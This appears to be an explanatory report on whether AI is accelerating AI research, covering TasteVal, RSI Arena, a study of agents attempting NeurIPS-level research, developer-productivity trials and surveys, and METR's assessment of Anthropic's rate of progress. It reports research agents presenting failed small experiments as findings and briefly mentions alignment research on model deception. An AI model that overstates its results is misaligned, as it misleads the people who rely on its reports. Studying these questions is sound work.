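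A follow-up in August went better. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trained models to score better on public benchmarks that test for bad behaviour. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), which covers ten kinds of failure including deception, reports that the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This result makes it less likely that such agents only find tricks that work on one small model. However, people had chosen the scores that the agents were trying to improve.

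### TasteVal and its two growth rates

An agent that writes correct code quickly can try many more ideas, so it may look like a better scientist than it is. TasteVal, published in October 2026, was designed to separate scientific skill from coding skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words. A fixed Coder agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Human experts use the same Coder, so their own programming speed doesn't affect how they perform.

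The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks in areas such as selecting training data, pre-training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote but did not use, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best human attempt sets the standard.

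Jaffe and Sherburn report two scores. The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need for the same result, so a model scores 2 if it takes 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40. The performance multiplier compares their results after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
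|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The margins of error are wide. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier could be from 1.15 to 4.37, and the intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in these individual estimates. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of speeding up.

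The two scores can grow at such different speeds because early experiments in an attempt usually bring larger gains than later ones. Near the end of an expert's attempt, a slightly better result can therefore take many more hours of computing. Suppose the result were proportional to the fifth root of computing time. Doubling the time would improve the result by only 15%, and doubling the result would take 32 times as long, which is five doublings. A compute multiplier that doubled every three months would then double the result about every 15 months, which is close to what Jaffe and Sherburn found.

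Diminishing returns could also explain why only the compute multiplier sped up. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold and final results became about three times as good. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, but final results became only 1.6 times as good. As models approach the experts' scores, extra compute improves results less, so a small improvement in the result counts as a large saving in compute. Taste may therefore not have started improving several times faster in December 2025.

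Reaching the same result with half the computing power is still a large gain for a company that is short of chips. But the performance multiplier is a better measure of whether AI finds things that experts don't, and the best model's lead on it is 14%.

### What the models did differently from the experts

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time and were more willing to abandon an idea halfway.

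To check whether the models had produced new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far each departed from published methods. Most tuned a known recipe or combined existing ones, and some changed a published component. None of them, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the models' best attempts, contained a component that was new to the literature.

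The experts didn't invent anything either. About 20% of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little to invent something new, or these tasks may not require it. The result shows that a model can beat good researchers at this kind of work without new ideas. We don't yet know how well it would do at work that requires them.

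The tasks also give AI an important advantage, because the Researcher can see how well each submission does and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The models were also compared with experts who had seen the scores, so these multipliers may understate the models' performance. Both multipliers fell by about half, so the test gave no evidence that progress is slower when the scoring rule is hidden.

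But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about one-thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert's. Models also did better when they had more time to think. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its compute multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, though the gain was within the margin of error. In those attempts, the model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and decided what result would make it stop an experiment, habits that supervisors try to teach students.

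### RSI Arena: training a whole assistant

Each TasteVal task covers one step of building a model. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents the much larger job of turning an NVIDIA language model that had only been through pre-training into a useful assistant. Each agent received the same model, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for calls to the AI model that powered it. Over six days, each agent chose its data, wrote its training code and decided which version to submit. The instructions did not name a target benchmark.

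All ten agents produced a working assistant. Huang and colleagues compared these with the assistant NVIDIA's staff had made from the same raw model. On each benchmark, 0 means no better than the raw model and 100 means equal to NVIDIA's version. The best assistant, made by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 benchmarks.

In blind comparisons, people rated NVIDIA's assistant at 1,182 points and Astra's at 1,161. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, and after Huang and colleagues adjusted for this, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. This is impressive for six days of unsupervised work. But NVIDIA's assistant ran with its reasoning mode off, which made it more comparable with the agents' models but presumably weakened its performance.

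The agents then had three more days to improve their models using people's votes. Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model gained the most, and its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Benchmark scores hardly changed, and their changes had no clear link to changes in the human ratings.

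RSI Arena is less impressive as a test of research taste than as a test of engineering. All the agents relied on public instruction data, and six then trained on preferences, so they mostly used standard recipes. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used only 19 of its 1,000 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to two that had each taken about 1,000. In the second stage, the agents together left more than 40% of their GPU time unused.

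RSI Arena compared ten models from the same period, so it can't show how fast models are improving. In its closest predecessor, PostTrainBench, agents trained small models for one known benchmark at a time. By April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions made by the small models' own developers scored 51%. The two tests differ too much in time, computing power and scoring for their results to show a trend.

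### Open questions and expert reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without using a score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a top AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had six days, access to the open web, extra computing and $3,000 for model calls, and it had to write a paper good enough for such a conference. The people who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper.

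The agents did all the engineering without help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the experiments unprincipled and thought the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, though one gave 3 out of 4 for originality.

The agents' main problems came after they had chosen their ideas. They proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken, then tested them on small synthetic or hand-assembled datasets. When the tests failed, they presented the failures as findings, even though the experiments were too small to justify that. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished early, with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

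The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds these reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results, when they should have designed a better experiment.

Two papers is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, so the software probably didn't cause them.

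Opus 4.8 took part in both this study and TasteVal, so its results can be compared more directly than usual. On TasteVal it nearly matched the best experts, with a compute multiplier of 0.84 and a final result of 1.01. On this study's open questions it fell far short of a publishable paper. The likely explanation is that on TasteVal it could see after every experiment whether its result had improved, while on the open questions it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, since its TasteVal attempts cost only about $190 each in model calls, and it left more than half of its $3,000 unspent on the open questions.

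An AI-written paper has passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described the AI Scientist in *Nature*. This system, from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote papers. The team sent three of the papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* reports that one scored above the bar for acceptance, with an average of 6.33, and two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand.

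The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so on average it would have accepted about two of three ordinary papers. People also supplied the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*. Sakana AI thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* reports that Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the system, agrees that the accepted paper was mediocre.

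Peer review is also a noisy measure of a paper's quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes, although Sakana AI did report its two failures.

### Does taste matter if most progress is incremental?

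Some researchers think AI could advance AI research without much taste. Jack Clark makes the fullest case for this in *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter. He compares most AI research to building with Lego rather than to discovering general relativity. Ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make a working system larger, fix what breaks and make it larger again. Clark quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is now very good at the perspiration. Even uncreative systems could therefore push the field forward, though more slowly than creative ones.

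Clark doesn't claim that AI is creative yet. He cites a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model to try to solve about 700 open problems. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians thought was of somewhat broader interest. He also finds it a mildly bad sign that no more striking example of AI creativity has replaced move 37, the famous move AlphaGo played when it beat a Go champion ten years earlier.

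RSI Arena and TasteVal give this argument some support. In RSI Arena, agents using standard recipes got most of the way to a professional team's result. On TasteVal, the best models beat experts, and neither group needed to invent anything. This fits Clark's view that ordinary research is mostly skilled assembly.

The reply is that even incremental work requires choosing the right experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* argues that taste multiplies the value of computing power, because a researcher who chooses well learns more from the same chips. It cites the forecast *AI 2027*, which held that hardware and waiting time would soon limit the gains from faster coding unless the choice of experiments also improved.

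Suppose a company can run 20 large experiments a year, and one in 20 of its ideas would work at full scale. Picking at random, it would find about one improvement a year. A researcher whose picks work one time in five would find about four. Writing the code a hundred times faster wouldn't change either number, because the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. Even if researchers spend most of their hours carrying out ideas, as Edison's remark about perspiration suggests, the choice of experiments accounts for most of the difference between a good year and a bad one.

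Automation makes this choice more important because AI can generate far more candidate experiments than anyone can run. Clark's argument is strongest when experiments need so few resources that a system can try nearly everything. It is much weaker for a three-month training run, which the company may be able to attempt only once.

TasteVal weakens the reply, though, because it measures how well AI systems choose experiments, and within a year they have gone from far behind the experts to slightly ahead of them. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that after this and similar results Clark moved his preferred year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. If the scarce skill were only picking the next experiment towards a known goal, it might not stay scarce for long.

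The remaining work is choosing the goal and recognizing when the evidence is good enough, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at this. Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually acquire taste, as it acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny. This is possible, but a system is harder to train when nobody can quickly tell whether it did well. Of 45 self-improving systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed, 69% depend on a target that a machine can check, such as a set of tests or a numerical score.

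Progress on such targets may not carry over to the rest of research. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that training a model to do well on one hard-to-check research benchmark would make it much better at others, because models would probably already be much stronger if such transfer were easy. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the newer models write clearly better reviews, that would be stronger evidence of taste than another doubling on TasteVal.

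## How much more do engineers and researchers produce with AI?

Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. Benchmark scores for AI systems working alone don't measure this. A model can score well and still save its user little time, because the user has to explain the job, wait for the answer, check it and repair it. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can see how the same week would have gone without AI. Randomised trials come closest, but the only clean one used models from early 2025. More recent evidence is mostly people's own estimates and counts of code.

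### METR's trials of open-source developers

The most careful measurement so far found that AI made experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were old, had strict quality standards and typically contained more than a million lines of code.

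Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average.

AI can lead people to write longer code or split one change into several, which can raise counts of code or finished tasks even if people get no more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by settling the tasks before the coin flip and comparing how long they took.

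The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off, with those in economics predicting a saving of 39% and those in machine learning 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which jobs would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

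Screen recordings give some idea of why work took longer with AI. The developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, presumably because they needed less help with them.

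Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have helped even at the time of the study. The sample was also small, and the developers reported their own working hours, though other ways of measuring the time showed a similar slowdown. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect will probably hold up better than the 19% figure, since they had used the tools for many hours on their own work and still thought AI had sped them up.

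In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Dividing the time tasks took without AI by the time they took with it gives the uplift in each trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
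| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The second trial suggests a speed-up, but both of its confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

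Leaving a few such jobs out of a trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour jobs that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour job that it cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer leaves the big job out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers were less likely to finish jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how many hours a job had taken.

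In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for larger gains in the same data. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on jobs where the developers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So there is no sign of a hidden group working several times as fast. But the analysis could only cover jobs that developers had agreed to submit, so the speed-up on the jobs they kept back is still largely unknown.

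METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, though it believes newer models speed developers up. One alternative is to assign each person, rather than each job, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular jobs, but even more of them would probably refuse to join.

### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys can at least reach people who would never give up AI for a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster they worked with AI and, separately, how much more valuable AI made their work. For one measure of value, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

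The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected speed to be higher because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with anything else, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. But if the website hardly matters to the project, AI may not have made the week more valuable.

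Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. There is some reason to doubt the first figure. Developers in METR's first trial, working at around the same time, estimated a very similar uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84. Most survey respondents did other kinds of work, so 1.3 might still have been right for them, but the trial shows that people's estimates can look modest and consistent and still be wrong.

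Seven respondents reported a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that their closer knowledge of the trial results made their answers more accurate, but they may have overcorrected or do different work.

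Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Their median of 2 is probably too high for technical workers in general, but it may not be too high for staff at AI companies.

The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of its research staff was much higher, about 4. Respondents compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded the unnecessary website. The staff also had a stronger model than most of METR's respondents and presumably knew better how to use it, so some of the difference between 2 and 4 is probably real.

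Anthropic discounts its own figure because it suspects that many respondents didn't consider the question's details carefully, and it cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. METR had similar complaints about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, including its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also considered the staff's twelvefold estimates that autumn very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

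Records of what people did with AI depend less on memory. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven technical employees' work with Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate how much time the agent saved them. The estimated speedup on tasks where they used it ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and believes the true gain was substantially lower. The estimates leave out the work people did without the agent, and a gain in speed can again overstate the gain in value.

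### Counting the code

Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the code added to the company's main codebase rose from the low single digits before Claude Code's preview launch in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase.

The share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of how much more engineers produce. If Claude wrote four-fifths of the code but engineers spent all the time they saved on checking it, the company would produce no more than before. Code per person is a better measure. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then, by Kwa's account, reached 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

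Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. It says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code, but an AI system can add unnecessary lines without being asked.

### From eight times the code to research uplift

Kwa, the METR researcher, tries to work out how much more research the extra code could represent. In a July 2026 note, he divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Let *β* be the share of time that went into coding before AI, and let code output rise by a factor *M* while the amount of other work stays the same. A standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas then gives the uplift *U* as

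*U* = *M*^*β*

Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. With *M* = 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be about 3.2.

The estimate depends heavily on *β*. The uplift would be 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, exactly 2 at a third, and 4.3 at 70%. Kwa is quite unsure of the right value and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before coding agents arrived.

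The Cobb-Douglas model also assumes a particular value for the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. When *σ* is close to zero, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When *σ* is high, either can largely replace the other. Kwa calculates, for a range of *σ* values, how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code.

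| *σ* | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding once it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in the little time that remains, they must be coding extremely fast, and they can spend the hours they save on other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. The effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to the square of *e*, about 7.4, where they balance.

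All these results depend on the assumption that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Under that assumption, the large amount of code they produced is evidence that it was worth producing. Kwa admits that this is doubtful, since people may also write code because it is convenient or more fun than it used to be. His colleagues at METR now write a lot of barely useful code, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project.

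AI code may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 to correct for this reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times. When Kwa combines this correction with a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

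Milder versions of both problems would still bring the uplift below 2. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains contributes nothing to research, the useful increase is 8/3, or about 2.7 times. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of 1.6.

Kwa replies that padding can't explain most of the rise. AI already wrote most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and he has heard that later models aren't much more verbose, so the further rise to 8 times should be mostly genuine. This answers the worry about longer code well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about useless code, which people have more reason to write as code gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

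### Much more code, slightly more software

Outside the AI companies, researchers have followed code further towards a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing and managing code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread.

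Three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, together raised the number of commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (versions packaged for others to use) rose by only 30%.

The contrast is even sharper for agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code. They raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%. On GitHub, that is 8.4 times as much code, close to Anthropic's eightfold figure, but only 1.2 times as many releases.

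Anthropic's uplift may not be 1.2. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who used to write very little. They estimate that commits rose 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active quarter. Anthropic counts only merged code, from professionals who work on code all day. A release is also a crude unit of output, since it can contain one small fix or a year's work. The data on agents end in December 2025, before the models behind most of Anthropic's increase came out.

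The comparison with the previous year isn't a randomised trial either, and people may adopt a tool just as they are getting busier. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two coding products that don't use AI. Commits rose by 14% after developers subscribed to one and by 23% after they started using the other. A bias of this size would explain little of the increase in commits after developers adopted AI tools, but it could explain much of the increase in releases if it affected releases as much as commits.

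People aren't using much more software either. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones.

Demirer and colleagues say the pattern arises because AI's output and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25. Kwa, by contrast, thinks the elasticity at Anthropic is at least 0.5. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since Demirer and colleagues look at each stage of production separately. But if the elasticity were 0.25 in Kwa's model, Anthropic's researchers would have to code about 270 times as fast as before to produce eight times as much code.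 It seems more likely that they would be writing more code than their research needs, in which case the model would overstate their uplift.

### Why uplift and acceleration differ

Even if we measured uplift accurately, we couldn't infer from it alone how much faster AI capability is growing. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and a researcher who works three times as fast doesn't get three times as many chips. People also still have to review the code, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

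Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed depends on uplift to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

By this formula, the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's March poll would have made research 2.1 times as fast. But Anthropic judged in its April report on Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the pace of progress. The staff may have overestimated their uplift, as Anthropic suspects, or extra labour may contribute less than Greenblatt's exponent implies. Kwa's central estimate, an uplift of 2.5, would make research about 1.7 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's assessment better.

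Uplift could also understate future acceleration. It measures what people produce with AI's help, so it leaves out research that AI systems do on their own. METR makes this point about its own survey figures. If agents start to run useful projects without supervision, a company's progress could speed up even if each employee produces no more than before.

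## Is AI already speeding up AI progress inside the companies?

Finding out whether AI capability is growing faster than before requires tracking the models themselves, including unreleased ones, as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate is very uncertain, outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it, and public benchmark scores show a much smaller change.

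### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon end it.

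Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models. It also shared data on the computing power it used for training, its training efficiency over the years, its number of employees, how much code they produced and how much it spent on running AI agents. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on topics fixed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well met often with METR's team, collected data and commented on the analysis, according to extracts from the assessment in thezvi.

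The data on unreleased models are the most valuable part, because a company's staff can use a model long before the public does. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which put it on the same timeline as the released ones. The Indian Express reports that three of these models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

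### A steeper line on the index

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's capabilities index to compare how fast the scores of successive Anthropic models rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Put another way, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to a passage of the assessment in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

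The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for error in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

One such assumption concerns how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose a new model solves the last tenth of a benchmark, which its predecessor couldn't. The harder those tasks are than the rest, the more the new model has improved. The scores alone don't show how much harder they are, so anyone building an index has to make an assumption. When METR varied this assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

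When METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The second explanation is convenient for Anthropic but plausible, since a developer can raise benchmark scores by training on similar problems without making its models equally better at other work.

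The comparison also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025, and METR thinks progress in that period may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year since, recent progress would be 1.9 times as fast. If a more typical earlier rate were 13 points a year, it would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had earlier raised the worry that the acceleration seen with Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new class, called Capybara, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic had simply trained a much bigger model than usual, its progress might slow again once computing power returned to trend.

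The newer internal models make it less likely that Mythos was a single step up in an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks someone could still argue for a single step from the public models alone, but not with the internal models included.

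All three figures mostly describe the same year, and the later ones include more data from the end of it. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore doesn't mean that progress sped up further in those few weeks.

METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on the index, the interviews and internal data, including evidence it can't publish. Most of the team agreed, though not all, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is sensible given the results above. The evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but it isn't enough to tell whether the speedup is moderate or very large.

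### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company's models can improve faster for reasons other than AI's help, most obviously more computing power. METR is confident that computing power doesn't explain the faster improvement at Anthropic. The company has kept increasing the computing power it uses for training, but that growth hasn't sped up in a way that could account for the change.

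This has a consequence that the 1.9 figure hides. Models improve partly because a company trains them with more computing power and partly because it finds better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of Anthropic's progress. If the half from computing power continued at its old pace, the half from better methods must have sped up 2.8 times to bring the total to 1.9:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9

The even split is only an illustration, but as long as computing power contributes at all and its contribution hasn't sped up, the search for better methods must have sped up more than the index did.

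Other causes are harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, argues that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is a better argument against a single breakthrough than against hiring, because a company can keep adding good people. METR saw Anthropic's headcount figures and presumably took them into account, but readers of the public version can't check how.

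METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The extra progress is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes added a little under 0.2 times the old rate. Applying the same 80% to METR's other results gives a wide range.

| Estimate | Overall acceleration | Acceleration due to AI, at 80% |
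|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Upper end of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Lowest alternative method | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest alternative method | 2.9 | 2.5 |

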